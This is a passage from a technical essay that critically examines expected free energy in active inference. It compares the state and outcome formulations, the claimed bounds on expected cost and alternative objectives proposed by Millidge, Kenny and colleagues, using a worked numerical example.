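The first root definition that Champion and colleagues consider is risk over outcomes plus ambiguity. The information-gain formula equals it. The two state formulas are upper bounds on it, and Champion and colleagues count them as recovered on the ground that minimizing an upper bound also minimizes the quantity below it. All four formulas are therefore available, but the paper gives no justification for this root beyond its intuitive appeal, because its authors knew of none, and the root restricts what the agent may prefer.

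The restriction comes from the target's likelihood. Preferences over outcomes have to be a mixture of the outcome probabilities that the states produce, with the state preferences as the weights. Under option A, that means

C(good) = 0.9 × C(first) + 0.1 × C(second)

and no choice of weights can take C(good) above 0.9 or below 0.1. A preference of 0.95 would need a weight of 1.0625 on the first context and −0.0625 on the second. Champion and colleagues give a case with noisier outcomes, where the likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.4. The 0.8 preference that works here is impossible there, since it would need weights of 2 and −1.

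A ceiling of 0.9 on C(good) caps the difference in utility between "good" and "bad" at ln 9, about 2.2 nats. In the previous section, option B beat option A only when that difference exceeded 3.68. An agent that obeys the restriction can therefore never prefer the good outcome strongly enough to choose B. The limit is odd because it comes only from the agent's best source of good outcomes failing one time in ten. A modeler can avoid it by giving up the state formulas and the target that goes with them. The two outcome formulas remain equal to each other for any C(o).

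The second root is risk over states plus ambiguity. It can take any preferences over states, and Champion and colleagues credit its justification to the 2022 textbook on active inference by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. The argument assumes that the agent's states will match its preferences at some future time and works back to the plans that would bring this about. In a version of this argument, Da Costa and colleagues show that if the agent ends up spread over states exactly as it prefers, the average surprisal of its plans, −ln Q(π), equals the average of risk over states plus β times ambiguity. Here β is the agent's average uncertainty about the plan divided by its average uncertainty about the outcome, both given the final state. The sum is the expected free energy only when β is 1, so the argument also requires these two uncertainties to be equal. Even then, the equality holds only between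 averages over plans, so it doesn't fix the score of each plan.

The energy formula follows exactly from this root. The two outcome formulas are only lower bounds on the score, and Champion and colleagues reject them because a plan can have a low lower bound and a high score. By their count, two formulas can be derived from the justified root, compared with four from the unjustified one.

The count is too favorable to the first root, because minimizing an upper bound doesn't always minimize the quantity it bounds either. Suppose the agent can influence its context, with option A's likelihoods and the same preferences as before. One plan makes the first context certain, and another gives it a probability of 0.7.

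| | First context certain | First context at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of "good" | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Risk over states | 0.134 | 0.106 |
| Risk over outcomes | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| G, state version | 0.459 | 0.432 |
| G, outcome version | 0.362 | 0.379 |

The state version favors the uncertain plan, while the outcome version favors the certain one. A plan's outcome score is never higher than its state score, so a low state score guarantees a low outcome score, but the plan with the lowest state score isn't necessarily the best one. If "recovered" means that a formula always ranks plans in the same order as the root, each root recovers only its own pair.

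### Which version researchers use

Kenny describes the outcome version as the standard definition and the state version as an alternative suggested in the 2022 textbook. Applied work fits that description. *EcoNet*, the multi-LLM system and *Normative active inference* (2025), a simulation about law and AI governance, all measure risk over outcomes. Recent theoretical papers are more divided. Corva and *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) measure risk over outcomes, while *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) measure it over states. The last of these briefly notes that a different G is common when the preferences concern observations.

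The choice between preferences over outcomes and preferences over hidden states can change how the options rank. If the agent's preferences concern only the context, options A and B have the same risk over states, 0.413, because neither changes the context. G is then 0.738 for A and 1.086 for B, and the difference is entirely due to ambiguity. A third option that gives "bad" every time in both contexts has no ambiguity, so its G is 0.413, the best of the three, although the agent would learn nothing from it. With preferences over outcomes and C(good) at 0.8, the third option's G is 1.609, the worst of the three.

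The state version is indifferent to "bad", which is reasonable for an agent that cares only about its context. The problem is that it also doesn't reward the agent for finding out which context it is in. It rewards low ambiguity instead, which often accompanies information gain but doesn't have to. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, low ambiguity draws the agent to the places with food, which are also where it can best resolve its uncertainty. A designer who wants an agent to be curious in general can't rely on the two coinciding.

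Champion and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Neural Computation* in February 2026, left open the possibility that someone might derive the outcome form from first principles, or find another way to split up the forecast and target that removes the conflict with the likelihood. Neither seems to have happened yet. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, October 2026) cites the paper, warns that the state and outcome forms are not automatically interchangeable, and adopts the state form for a comparison with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Specifying the form is sensible because readers then know which score is meant, but it leaves open which form an agent ought to use.

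## The derivation from expected negative log evidence

So far G has been a definition. Many writers on active inference also argue that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to choose plans with low G, and that G bounds expected cost in the way variational free energy bounds surprisal. The argument for the first claim works only if G is the free energy of a plan, so it depends on the second.

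### The self-consistency argument

The argument dates from 2015. *Generalised free energy and active inference* sets it out as a proof by contradiction, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Living things persist by keeping surprisal low, and they do this by minimizing variational free energy, F. They can change their beliefs to fit the outcomes, or act to change the outcomes.
2. An agent acts by carrying out what it believes it will do. It therefore has beliefs about its own plans, and these beliefs need a prior, a probability for each plan before any outcome arrives.
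3. Suppose the prior did not favor plans that minimize free energy. The agent would infer that it was following some other plan, and would go on to follow it.
4. Such an agent would not minimize free energy, which contradicts the starting point. So the agent must expect to choose plans that minimize free energy.

*Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* calls this the only self-consistent prior belief about plans. Friston and colleagues wrote in 2025 that planning emerges from placing such a prior over paths.

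The second step is the unusual one because the agent predicts what it will do and its actions fulfil the prediction, whereas in most theories of decision an agent works out which plan is best and then does it. *Deep temporal models and active inference* justifies including action on the grounds that beliefs cannot affect outcomes, so only action can reduce surprise.

Even if one grants all four steps, the contradiction shows only that plans with low free energy should be more probable. It doesn't show that the probabilities should follow a softmax, which is the formula researchers take from it. In the running example, an agent that uses the softmax chooses option B 44 percent of the time, although B has the higher, and therefore worse, score. Taken strictly, the argument implies that the best plan should get all the probability.

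A more serious gap is that the argument leaves the free energy of a plan undefined. F has no value without an outcome, and the outcomes of a plan haven't happened yet. *Generalised free energy and active inference* shows that if one applies F anyway, the likelihood term counts only for outcomes the agent has already seen. For future time steps, only a complexity term remains, which is the divergence of the agent's beliefs about future states from those its transition model predicts. That term contains no preferences or outcomes. It is the same for options A and B, since neither changes the context, so F leaves the two equally probable.

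The paper calls this result unsatisfying, because the agent knows that outcomes will arrive. It therefore assumes that agents select the plan they expect to lead to the lowest free energy, and it introduces G by definition. It describes G as a "slightly unusual objective function". Kenny compares the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle in physics, which yields equations of motion only once someone has specified the quantity it applies to. Similarly, he says, the free energy principle does not precisely define the objective for future action. Millidge and colleagues agree, and add that researchers have simply assumed that G is the required quantity.

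*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) gets from variational free energy (F) to expected free energy (G) by analogy. F is surprisal plus a KL divergence. In this analogy, the log evidence becomes the log evidence expected under the predicted outcomes, and the divergence becomes mutual information, another name for information gain. But F adds the divergence while G subtracts the information gain, and an analogy can't explain the change of sign.

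*Planning and navigation as active inference* sketches something closer to a derivation, in which an agent that minimizes surprise must choose plans that minimize expected surprise or, if it can infer only approximately, expected free energy. On this argument, G stands in for expected surprisal as F stands in for surprisal. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) write the claim as an inequality that one can check, with G greater than or equal to expected surprisal.

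### Applying Jensen's inequality

The derivation starts by treating expected cost as a kind of surprisal. In the biased model C(o,s), summing over contexts gives the probability of an outcome, C(o). For "good" under option A, this is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8. Within that model, C(o) serves as the evidence and −ln C(o) as the surprisal. Averaging −ln C(o) over predicted outcomes gives the expected negative log evidence, which for option A is the expected cost of 0.916.

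(This is not the surprisal the agent should actually expect. That is the entropy of its predictions, 0.693. *Planning and navigation as active inference* equates expected surprise with entropy, which is correct only when one distribution both predicts the outcomes and scores them.)

The next move copies the derivation of F. Multiply and divide by a distribution over states, here the predicted states Q(s|π), and then apply Jensen's inequality:

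−ln C(o) = −ln Σₛ Q(s|π) [C(o,s) / Q(s|π)] ≤ Σₛ Q(s|π) [ln Q(s|π) − ln C(o,s)]

This holds for every outcome, so it also holds on average over the outcomes that the plan is predicted to produce:

expected cost ≤ Σ Q(o|π) Q(s|π) [ln Q(s|π) − ln C(o,s)]

The expression in brackets is the same as in the definition of G, but the weights are different. G weights each pair of outcome and context by its joint probability, Q(o,s|π). The bound instead uses the product of the outcome's and the context's separate (marginal) probabilities, as if the two were independent.

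For option A, the weights are as follows:

| Outcome | Context | Value in brackets | Weight in the bound | Weight in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | first | −0.365 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| good | second | 1.833 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| bad | first | 3.219 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| bad | second | 1.022 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Weighted average | | | 1.427 | 0.548 |

For option A, the valid bound is 1.427, which is above the expected cost of 0.916, but G is 0.548, which is below it. The inequality that Tschantz and colleagues wrote therefore has the wrong direction for this option.

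The weights matter so much because they determine the sign of one part of the expression in brackets. Since C(o,s) is C(o) Q(s|o,π), the expression splits into −ln C(o), which averages to 0.916 under either set of weights, and ln [Q(s|π) / Q(s|o,π)], which compares the beliefs before and after the outcome. Averaged over the belief held before the outcome, this second part is a KL divergence and comes to +0.511, so the score penalizes a plan for being informative. Averaged over the belief held after the outcome, it is a KL divergence with a minus sign and comes to −0.368, so the score rewards a plan for being informative.

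*Generalised free energy and active inference* also describes G as the variational free energy expected under the agent's predictions. That description fits the valid bound better. Take an agent that uses the biased model and keeps its belief at (0.5, 0.5) whatever it sees. Its F is 0.734 after a good outcome and 2.120 after a bad one, and the average is 1.427. (If the agent updates its belief on each outcome, the average falls to 0.916. This is the free energy of the future, which Millidge and colleagues regard as the proper extension of F.)

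Option B gives the same outcomes in both contexts, so the product of marginals equals the joint distribution, and the bound, the expected cost and G are all 0.778. Minimizing the bound therefore favors B over A by a wide margin, while minimizing G favors A.

### A bound in the wrong direction

If the agent's inference is exact, G equals expected cost minus information gain. Because information gain is never negative, G is then a lower bound on expected cost.

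When F is an upper bound on surprisal, an agent that reduces F to 0.7 has a surprisal of at most 0.7. G is a lower bound on expected cost, so a low G does not guarantee a low cost. For example, suppose a variant of option A gives "good" every time in the first context and "bad" every time in the second. The predicted outcomes are still half good and half bad, so the expected cost is still 0.916. But a single outcome now reveals the context, so the information gain rises from 0.368 to 0.693 and G falls from 0.548 to 0.223. G has improved only because the gap between it and the cost has widened. (The valid Jensen bound is infinite here, because it gives weight to pairs of outcome and context that cannot occur.) As Millidge and colleagues point out, tightening a lower bound means maximizing it.

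Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, who co-wrote *Scaling active inference*, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that showed the problem with the bound. The mistake did not affect the earlier paper's experiments, because its agents computed an expected reward term and two information gains directly and added them together. They learned control tasks with about a tenth of the data that a strong conventional baseline needed. That is decent evidence that G is a useful score, but it doesn't support the inequality, which the program never used.

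### When poor inference rescues the bound

There is one exception. The calculation so far assumed that the agent will update its beliefs correctly. Without that assumption, Millidge and colleagues obtain a third term:

G = expected cost + posterior error − information gain

Posterior error is the expected KL divergence from the belief the agent will reach to the belief it should reach. If this error is larger than the information gain, G is an upper bound on the expected cost.

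The table shows this for option A, whose expected cost is 0.916 in every row. The first column gives the probability the agent assigns, after seeing the outcome, to the context that the outcome indicates. The correct probability is 0.9.

| Belief after the outcome | Posterior error | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the outcome) | 0.511 | 0 | 1.427 |
| 0.7 (updates too little) | 0.154 | 0.082 | 0.988 |
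| 0.9 (correct) | 0 | 0.368 | 0.548 |
| 1 (jumps to certainty) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.329 |

G crosses the expected negative log evidence when the belief reaches about 0.73. For an agent that learns less than this from the outcome, G is a valid upper bound, and for an agent that ignores the outcome, G equals the Jensen bound. So G is a bound only for agents that infer poorly. Millidge and colleagues expect such agents to be rare, because variational inference is meant to reduce posterior error and agents that minimize G look for information gain. The bottom row is also a little worrying, because an agent that jumps to conclusions gives option A a better score than an agent that reasons correctly. It does so because it counts its own overconfidence as information.

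Whether a program's G can exceed the expected negative log evidence depends on how the program calculates G. The form that adds risk over outcomes to ambiguity uses only predictions, preferences and likelihoods. It doesn't use the posterior, so it has no posterior error and can never exceed the expected negative log evidence.

The version of G with preferences over hidden states adds the gap worked out in the previous section, which Da Costa and colleagues call the expected evidence bound. With the earlier preference of 0.875 for the first context, G for option A was 0.738, below the expected cost of 0.916. Raising that preference to 0.99 increases the gap from 0.190 to 1.138 and G to 1.940, above the new expected cost of 1.170. The state version can therefore be above or below the expected cost, however good the agent's inference is.

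### Two repairs and a related proof

Getting from the valid bound to G requires replacing the product of marginals with the joint distribution. Millidge and colleagues consider two assumptions that would allow this.

One possible assumption is that outcomes and hidden states are independent, so that their joint distribution is the product of their marginals. But hidden states are useful to an agent only because outcomes tell it something about them. If the two are independent, an outcome carries no information about the hidden state, and the information gain is zero.

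The other assumption is that the belief before the outcome equals the belief after it, Q(s|π) = Q(s|o,π). Information gain is the divergence between those two beliefs, so it is zero again. Limiting the assumption to planning, and having the agent do its real inference later with another objective, doesn't help G, because G's information gain is itself part of the planning score.

If the agent's posterior is exact, these assumptions are equivalent, because two variables are independent precisely when learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Option B satisfies them, so the derivation is sound for B and for any other plan from which the agent learns nothing. For those plans, though, G is just the expected cost.

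Saying that the two beliefs are only approximately equal doesn't help much. For option A, the step from the valid bound to G changes the value by 0.879 nats, more than G itself. If the beliefs were close enough to make this change negligible, the information gain would also be negligible.

Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis, which Millidge and colleagues also examine, uses a slightly different derivation that starts from the KL divergence between the agent's predictions about states and outcomes and the biased model. That divergence can't be negative, and rearranging it shows that the free energy of the future is at least as large as the entropy of the predicted outcomes. This holds for option A, where the free energy of the future is 0.916 and the entropy is 0.693. Parr then assumes that the prior and posterior are the same and replaces the free energy of the future with G. The inequality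 now fails for option A, because G is 0.548, which is less than the entropy.

Millidge and colleagues allow that the assumption might be defensible in continuous time. Once inference has settled, beliefs hardly change from one instant to the next, so the prior and posterior almost coincide. They leave open whether a deeper connection exists in the continuous-time case. In the discrete-time models that use G, each outcome can change the belief substantially, as it does for option A.

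### Adding up the steps of a path

Plans usually last for several steps. G for a whole path has the same form as G for one step, with sequences of states and outcomes in place of single ones. Computing it exactly is expensive, since ten possible states over twelve steps make a trillion possible sequences. Researchers therefore assume that beliefs about the path factorize over time:

Q(s₁, s₂, …|π) ≈ Q(s₁|π) Q(s₂|π) …

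C(o₁, s₁, o₂, s₂, …) ≈ C(o₁) Q(s₁|o₁) C(o₂) Q(s₂|o₂) …

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score for the path splits into one G for each step. The objective then becomes a KL divergence between the agent's probabilities for plans, Q(π), and exp(−ΣG), and the best Q(π) is the softmax of −ΣG. This softmax did not follow from the self-consistency argument. The derivation still starts from the path version of G, so it doesn't explain why an agent should care about G.

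The factorization treats the state at each step as a separate unknown, which would be right if the context were drawn afresh at every step. Two outcomes from option A would then concern two different contexts, with a combined uncertainty of 1.386 nats, and the agent would gain 0.368 nats about each, or 0.736 in total.

Because the context stays the same in the running example, the sum overstates the information gained from choosing A twice. The true gain is 0.514 nats, and the excess of 0.222 nats is the information that the first outcome already gives about the second.

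The error always goes in this direction when each outcome depends only on the state at its own step. Ambiguity adds up correctly over time, but the joint entropy of several outcomes is never more than the sum of their separate entropies, so a sum over steps can overstate the information in a path and never understates it. The overstatement gets worse with longer plans:

| Times A is chosen | Information gain, summed over steps | Actual information gain |
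|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 1.104 | 0.598 |
| 5 | 1.840 | 0.663 |
| 10 | 3.681 | 0.691 |

This can change which plan scores best. With the usual sum, five choices of A score 2.741 and five choices of B score 3.888, where lower is better. Under this score, the best plan is A every time, because the formula counts as much information from the fifth look at the same context as from the first. With the actual information gain, five choices of A score 3.918, slightly worse than B. The best fixed five-step plan takes A twice and B three times, and scores 3.651. The second use of A barely improves the score, and a third would worsen it.

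Summing also moves the score further from the expected cost, which it should bound. For two choices of A, the expected cost is 1.833 and the valid Jensen bound is 3.076. G is 1.318 when computed with the actual information gain, and the usual sum is 1.096.

An agent that rescores its plans after each outcome limits the effect of the error, because it carries out only one step before correcting its beliefs, but the error can still affect that step. A proper calculation would start each step from the belief that the earlier outcomes had produced, as Millidge and colleagues do in their derivation for whole paths. To do this for G, the agent would need a belief for every possible history of outcomes. With two possible outcomes per step, there are 1,024 histories after ten steps. The factorization avoids this growth.

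### When there is nothing left to learn

Defenders of G reply that the bound may be loose for a while but becomes exact in the long run. An agent that minimizes G seeks out information, and as it learns, the information left to gain shrinks towards zero. When none is left, G equals the expected cost. They add that the knowledge gathered along the way may bring better outcomes than the agent would otherwise have reached.

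If the agent in the example became certain that it was in the first context, option A would have an expected cost of 0.362 and no information gain, so its G would also be 0.362. A would then be better than B on both expected cost and G. The agent might never have found this out if it had started by minimizing expected cost, because it would have chosen B, which reveals nothing about the context.

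However, the reply does not successfully defend the derivation, because it gives no reason to prefer G while some plan still offers information. Only then can G and expected cost recommend different plans. Once no plan offers information, the two scores are the same, so an argument that G is justified at that stage is equally an argument for expected cost.

Not every agent reaches that stage. Suppose the context has a 10 percent chance of switching between one choice and the next. An agent that knew the context for certain would return to a belief of (0.9, 0.1) by its next choice, and option A would offer another 0.146 nats of information, so the gap would never close for good. An agent with a strong enough preference for good outcomes would choose B from the start and stay uncertain about the context indefinitely. Because B gives no information about the context, G for the plan it follows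 would equal the expected cost from the beginning, while G for the plan it rejected would stay below that plan's expected cost.

Millidge and colleagues accept the reply as a heuristic. They observe that reinforcement learning researchers have long defended curiosity bonuses in the same way, as hurting in the short run and helping later, without claiming to derive them from a bound. They suspect that a real derivation of the best way to explore would need a model with connected time steps, so that an agent can use what it learned at one step in later steps. The factorization over time removes that connection.

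## Variational free energy carried into the future

The failed bound does not determine what variational free energy becomes when we extend it to the future without trying to derive G. Any extension has to average over the outcomes the agent predicts, so the remaining choice is which belief to put in the formula.

### The free energy of the future

When an agent computes F, it has already seen the outcome, and the belief in the formula is the one it holds afterwards. Millidge and colleagues keep this feature. They take each outcome that a plan might bring, work out F for the belief the agent would then hold, and average over the predicted outcomes. The biased model C(o,s) replaces the ordinary one, so that the score reflects what the agent wants:

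free energy of the future(π) = Σ Q(o,s|π) [ln Q(s|o,π) − ln C(o,s)]

G has the same weights and the same biased model:

G(π) = Σ Q(o,s|π) [ln Q(s|π) − ln C(o,s)]

The free energy of the future differs from G only in that it contains the belief after the outcome, Q(s|o,π), instead of the belief before it, Q(s|π). Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković had already proposed an equivalent quantity in 2018 under the name "predicted free energy", as Millidge and colleagues acknowledge.

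Millidge and colleagues require that minimizing an extension of F make the agent's beliefs more accurate, and that the extension be an upper bound on the expected negative log evidence, which here is the expected cost. The derivation of the bound follows that of F, but multiplies and divides by Q(s|o,π). In the previous section, using Q(s|π) gave the wrong weights, a product of marginals. With Q(s|o,π), the weights are Q(o|π) Q(s|o,π), which is the joint distribution, so the derivation needs no further assumption.

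For option A, the terms are as follows:

| Outcome | Context | Weight | Bracket in the free energy of the future | Bracket in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | first | 0.45 | 0.223 | −0.365 |
| good | second | 0.05 | 0.223 | 1.833 |
| bad | first | 0.05 | 1.609 | 3.219 |
| bad | second | 0.45 | 1.609 | 1.022 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.916 | 0.548 |

In the free energy of the future, the bracketed term has the same value in both contexts, because C(o,s) is C(o) Q(s|o,π) and the posterior cancels, leaving −ln C(o), the cost of the outcome. When the agent's inference is exact, the free energy of the future is therefore the expected cost, 0.916 for A and 0.778 for B.

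When inference is not exact, the free energy of the future is the expected cost plus the posterior error. For the four beliefs compared in the previous section (0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1), the free energy of the future under option A is 1.427, 1.070, 0.916 and 1.022. The correct belief, 0.9, gives the lowest value, as it does for F, whereas G was lowest for a belief of 1. An agent could therefore set its beliefs by minimizing the free energy of the future, but not by minimizing G.

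### Why G is smaller by the information gain

Subtracting G from the free energy of the future removes the biased model, because ln C(o,s) appears in both:

free energy of the future − G = Σ Q(o,s|π) ln [Q(s|o,π) / Q(s|π)]

For each outcome, the sum over states on the right is the KL divergence from the belief before the outcome to the belief after it. Averaged over outcomes, that is the information gain. So

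G = free energy of the future − information gain

For A this is 0.916 − 0.368 = 0.548, and for B it is 0.778 − 0 = 0.778. The proof doesn't depend on how the biased model represents preferences, or on whether the agent's posterior is exact, so the identity holds in general.

Millidge and colleagues call this a theoretically unsatisfying account of where G comes from. Much of the appeal of G is that curiosity seems to emerge from minimizing free energy, but here someone has to subtract the information gain by hand. They think the free energy principle leaves room for other scores, and they cite Biehl and co-workers, who suggested in 2018 using other measures of curiosity in its place.

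### Why the sign reverses

When an agent sees the outcome of option A and updates correctly, the complexity term in its F is 0.368 nats, whether the outcome is good or bad. Complexity is the divergence from the belief before the outcome to the belief after it, so its average over outcomes is A's information gain. F adds this amount after the outcome, whereas G subtracts it beforehand.

This is partly because the agent chooses a belief when it minimizes F and a plan when it minimizes G. When it minimizes F, the outcome is fixed, and the complexity term only stops the agent from moving its belief further than the outcome justifies. When it minimizes G, Bayes' rule determines how far each outcome will move the belief, and minimizing G favors plans whose outcomes will move it a long way.

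An agent that is slow to change its beliefs without good evidence need not be keen to collect good evidence, though it can sensibly be both. The complexity term in variational free energy keeps its plus sign when averaged over future outcomes. The minus sign appears in expected free energy, G, because the formula for G replaces the belief after the outcome with the belief before it.

To see the effect of this replacement when the outcome is known, suppose the agent has just seen "good" and puts its ordinary model, rather than the biased one, into the formula for G. The result is 0.325, which is the inaccuracy without the complexity. An agent that set its beliefs by minimizing this quantity would become certain that it was in the first context, where the inaccuracy is only 0.105. Millidge and colleagues therefore point out that G does not become F when the outcome is known, and that agents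 using G need one formula for perception and another for planning.

### Does the free energy of the future discourage exploration?

According to Millidge and colleagues, an agent that minimizes the free energy of the future pursues reward "while trying to explore as little as possible". They split the biased model into a likelihood and a prior, as is done to separate F into complexity and accuracy. The complexity term is then the information gain with a plus sign, so minimizing the free energy of the future appears to penalize informative plans.

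In the example, however, the two parts of this split are not independent. For option A, the complexity is 0.368 and the other part, which is G itself, is 0.548, for a total of 0.916. G falls by one nat for every nat of information the plan provides, so the penalty in the complexity term cancels this reward in G.

(The split is also slightly irregular. It uses the agent's real prior over contexts, (0.5, 0.5), but the biased model's own prior is (0.74, 0.26). As a result, the implied likelihood of "good" in the first context is 0.72 / 0.5 = 1.44, which isn't a probability. With the biased model's own prior, the complexity is 0.499 and the inaccuracy is 0.417, and the total is still 0.916.)

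So in this case the free energy of the future neither rewards nor penalizes gaining information. The appendix of the same paper implies this, since it shows that the free energy of the future reduces to the expected negative log evidence when the posterior is exact. Millidge and colleagues are right that extending F into the future doesn't produce curiosity, but the stronger claim that it discourages exploration doesn't hold when preferences are over outcomes and inference is exact.

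It can hold for other biased models. For any of them,

free energy of the future = expected cost + Σₒ Q(o|π) KL[Q(s|o,π) ‖ C(s|o)]

where C(s|o) is the posterior according to the biased model. The last term is never negative, so the free energy of the future can't reward information by dropping below the expected cost. Whether it penalizes information depends on C(s|o). Three choices for option A, each with a preference of 0.8 for "good", give these values:

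| Biased model | Free energy of the future | G |
|---|---|---|
| C(o) Q(s given o,π): preferences over outcomes, with the agent's real posterior | 0.916 | 0.548 |
| P(o given s) C(s): preferences over contexts, with the real likelihood | 1.106 | 0.738 |
| C(o) Q(s given π): preferences over outcomes, with outcomes independent of contexts | 1.284 | 0.916 |

Each row differs by the information gain of 0.368. The model in the last row does penalize learning. In that model, outcomes carry no information about the context, so any revision of the agent's belief counts as an error. G only removes that penalty.

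With preferences over contexts, the free energy of the future is the risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, or 0.413 + 0.693 for A. The agent can learn something from a plan only if its outcome is uncertain, so the entropy term always adds to the free energy of an informative plan. But it adds just as much for a coin toss that reveals nothing.

### Kenny's two approximations

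Kenny reaches the same quantity from a different starting point, the idea that G should be the expected value of a variational free energy. He asks which assumptions lead to the formulas in the literature. Without approximations, his expression is the risk over states plus the entropy of the outcomes, which is the free energy of the future with preferences over states. Its value for option A is 1.106.

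Two approximations lead from there to the standard definition of G. The first treats the belief after the outcome as equal to the belief before it, Q(s|o,π) ≈ Q(s|π), which gives the state version of G, risk over states plus ambiguity. The second also replaces the model with C(o) Q(s|o,π), which gives the outcome version, expected cost minus information gain. For option A, the first approximation lowers the score from 1.106 to 0.738, and the difference of 0.368 is exactly the expected information gain. The second lowers the score by another 0.190, to 0.548.

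Kenny calls the combination "clearly problematic" because it makes states and outcomes independent, so the information gain it is supposed to produce would be zero. He finds that two papers openly state the replacement of the model, while several other surveys and tutorials simply take G as a definition.

His equations also show how a formula can keep an information term after such an assumption. He uses the approximation Q(s|o,π) ≈ Q(s|π) twice. He first uses it to change the belief inside the brackets, which leaves the product of marginals as the weights. He then uses it in the opposite direction to turn those weights back into the joint distribution. An agent that kept its belief at (0.5, 0.5) whatever it saw would have an expected free energy in this sense of 1.617 under option A, not 0.738. The 0.738 comes from assuming that the agent learns nothing but still averaging over outcomes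 that depend on the context.

Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, studied beliefs that treat all the hidden variables as independent of each other. They show that G then simplifies so far that the agent seeks unambiguous states regardless of which outcomes it prefers. Their example agent, Bob, chooses between eating and sleeping and prefers to feel fed, but under this assumption his preference would have no effect. They compare such an agent's behavior to the repetitive actions common in autism. In the running example, the agent would choose the option that always gives "bad", because that option has no ambiguity.

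### One divergence for perception and action

Kenny's own proposal is to drop G and use a single KL divergence for both perception and action:

KL[q(s,o) ‖ p(s,o)]

Here s and o stand for whole sequences of states and outcomes, past and future. For outcomes the agent has already seen, q puts all its probability on what happened. Future outcomes are hidden variables, like the states, and q links them to the states through the model's likelihood. The divergence is then the sum of the variational free energy of the outcomes so far and the divergence of the predicted future states from those expected under the model.

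To choose between plans, the agent replaces the model's expectations about future states with its preferences and picks the plan with the lowest divergence. For a single step, this divergence is the risk over states. It equals the free energy of the future minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so for option A it is 1.106 − 0.693 = 0.413. Kenny calls the entropy a regularizer and suggests it might guard against overconfident predictions, but says only experiments can show whether this is useful in practice.

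The proposal has a solid computational advantage. Standard variational methods guarantee that no step raises the objective, but only when the objective is a KL divergence. G is not one, so optimizing beliefs with it requires a different algorithm. Kenny also points out that when the preferences over states are known, an agent could compute the divergence in the opposite order, from preferences to predictions, with much less computation.

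However, the single divergence doesn't make the agent in the example explore, because every option has the same risk over states. Preferring to be in a particular context gives the agent no reason to find out which context it is in.

Kenny argues that minimizing the divergence should tend to increase information gain, because the divergence has a lower bound in which information gain appears with a minus sign. He grants that this is not guaranteed, because the bound has another term that also depends on the agent's predictions. In the example, the other term cancels the effect completely. The bound for A is 0.591 − 0.368 = 0.223, and the 0.591 is the risk over outcomes, 0.223, plus the same information gain, 0.368.

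### The free energy of the expected future

The lower bound in Kenny's argument is what he calls the free energy of the expected future, a name he takes from Millidge and colleagues, who proposed it as a replacement for G. They start from the idea that an agent should act so that what it predicts matches what it wants. The score is therefore the divergence between the predictions and the biased model, both taken as joint distributions over states and outcomes:

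free energy of the expected future(π) = Σ Q(o,s|π) [ln Q(o,s|π) − ln C(o,s)]

The agent uses an accurate model for inference and a separate biased model to represent its preferences, so the preferences can't distort its beliefs about the world. The score also reduces to F when the outcome is known, as long as the two models match for the present. Millidge and colleagues justify this condition by arguing that an agent gains nothing by wishing the present were different. One formula could then serve both perception and planning, which G can't do.

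Splitting the formula gives

free energy of the expected future = Σₛ Q(s|π) KL[P(o|s) ‖ C(o)] − information gain

The new score has the same information gain as G, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that agents using the two scores will "necessarily show identical epistemic behaviour". They add that it has an extra exploratory term, because it equals G minus the ambiguity and so draws agents toward states with uncertain outcomes.

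The example contradicts the claim of identical behavior. Option A scores 0.591 − 0.368 = 0.223 and option B scores 0.105 − 0 = 0.105, so the agent chooses B and learns nothing. Under G it would choose A. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) splits the joint divergence into a risk over outcomes and a gap between posteriors, the same split that earlier separated the two versions of G. With preferences over outcomes and exact inference, the posteriors are the same, so the free energy of the expected future here is just the risk over outcomes.

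Two other options that give "good" half the time are useful to compare with A and B. One is a coin toss whose result has nothing to do with the context. The other is the previous section's variant of A, which reveals the context completely.

| | Coin toss | Option A | Fully revealing option | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "good" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0 |
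| Ambiguity | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Free energy of the future | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.778 |
| G | 0.916 | 0.548 | 0.223 | 0.778 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.105 |

Only G differs between the three options that give "good" half the time. The entropy of the predicted outcomes is the sum of information gain and ambiguity. The free energy of the future is just the expected cost, G is the expected cost minus the information gain, and the free energy of the expected future is the expected cost minus the whole entropy. An agent that minimizes the free energy of the expected future therefore values a coin toss as highly as a test that settles the question, because their outcomes are equally unpredictable.

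Millidge and colleagues (2021) generalize the argument for exploration. They distinguish "evidence objectives", which minimize expected cost, from "divergence objectives", which minimize the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. They argue that evidence objectives lead at best to random exploration, while divergence objectives lead agents to seek information because they increase the entropy of future outcomes. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* uses the same distinction to relate many exploration methods. But an agent can also raise the entropy of its outcomes by choosing noisy ones, and Millidge and colleagues note that a divergence objective increases the noise term as well. Their argument therefore supports seeking varied outcomes, which may sometimes lead an agent to learn things, more than it supports seeking information.

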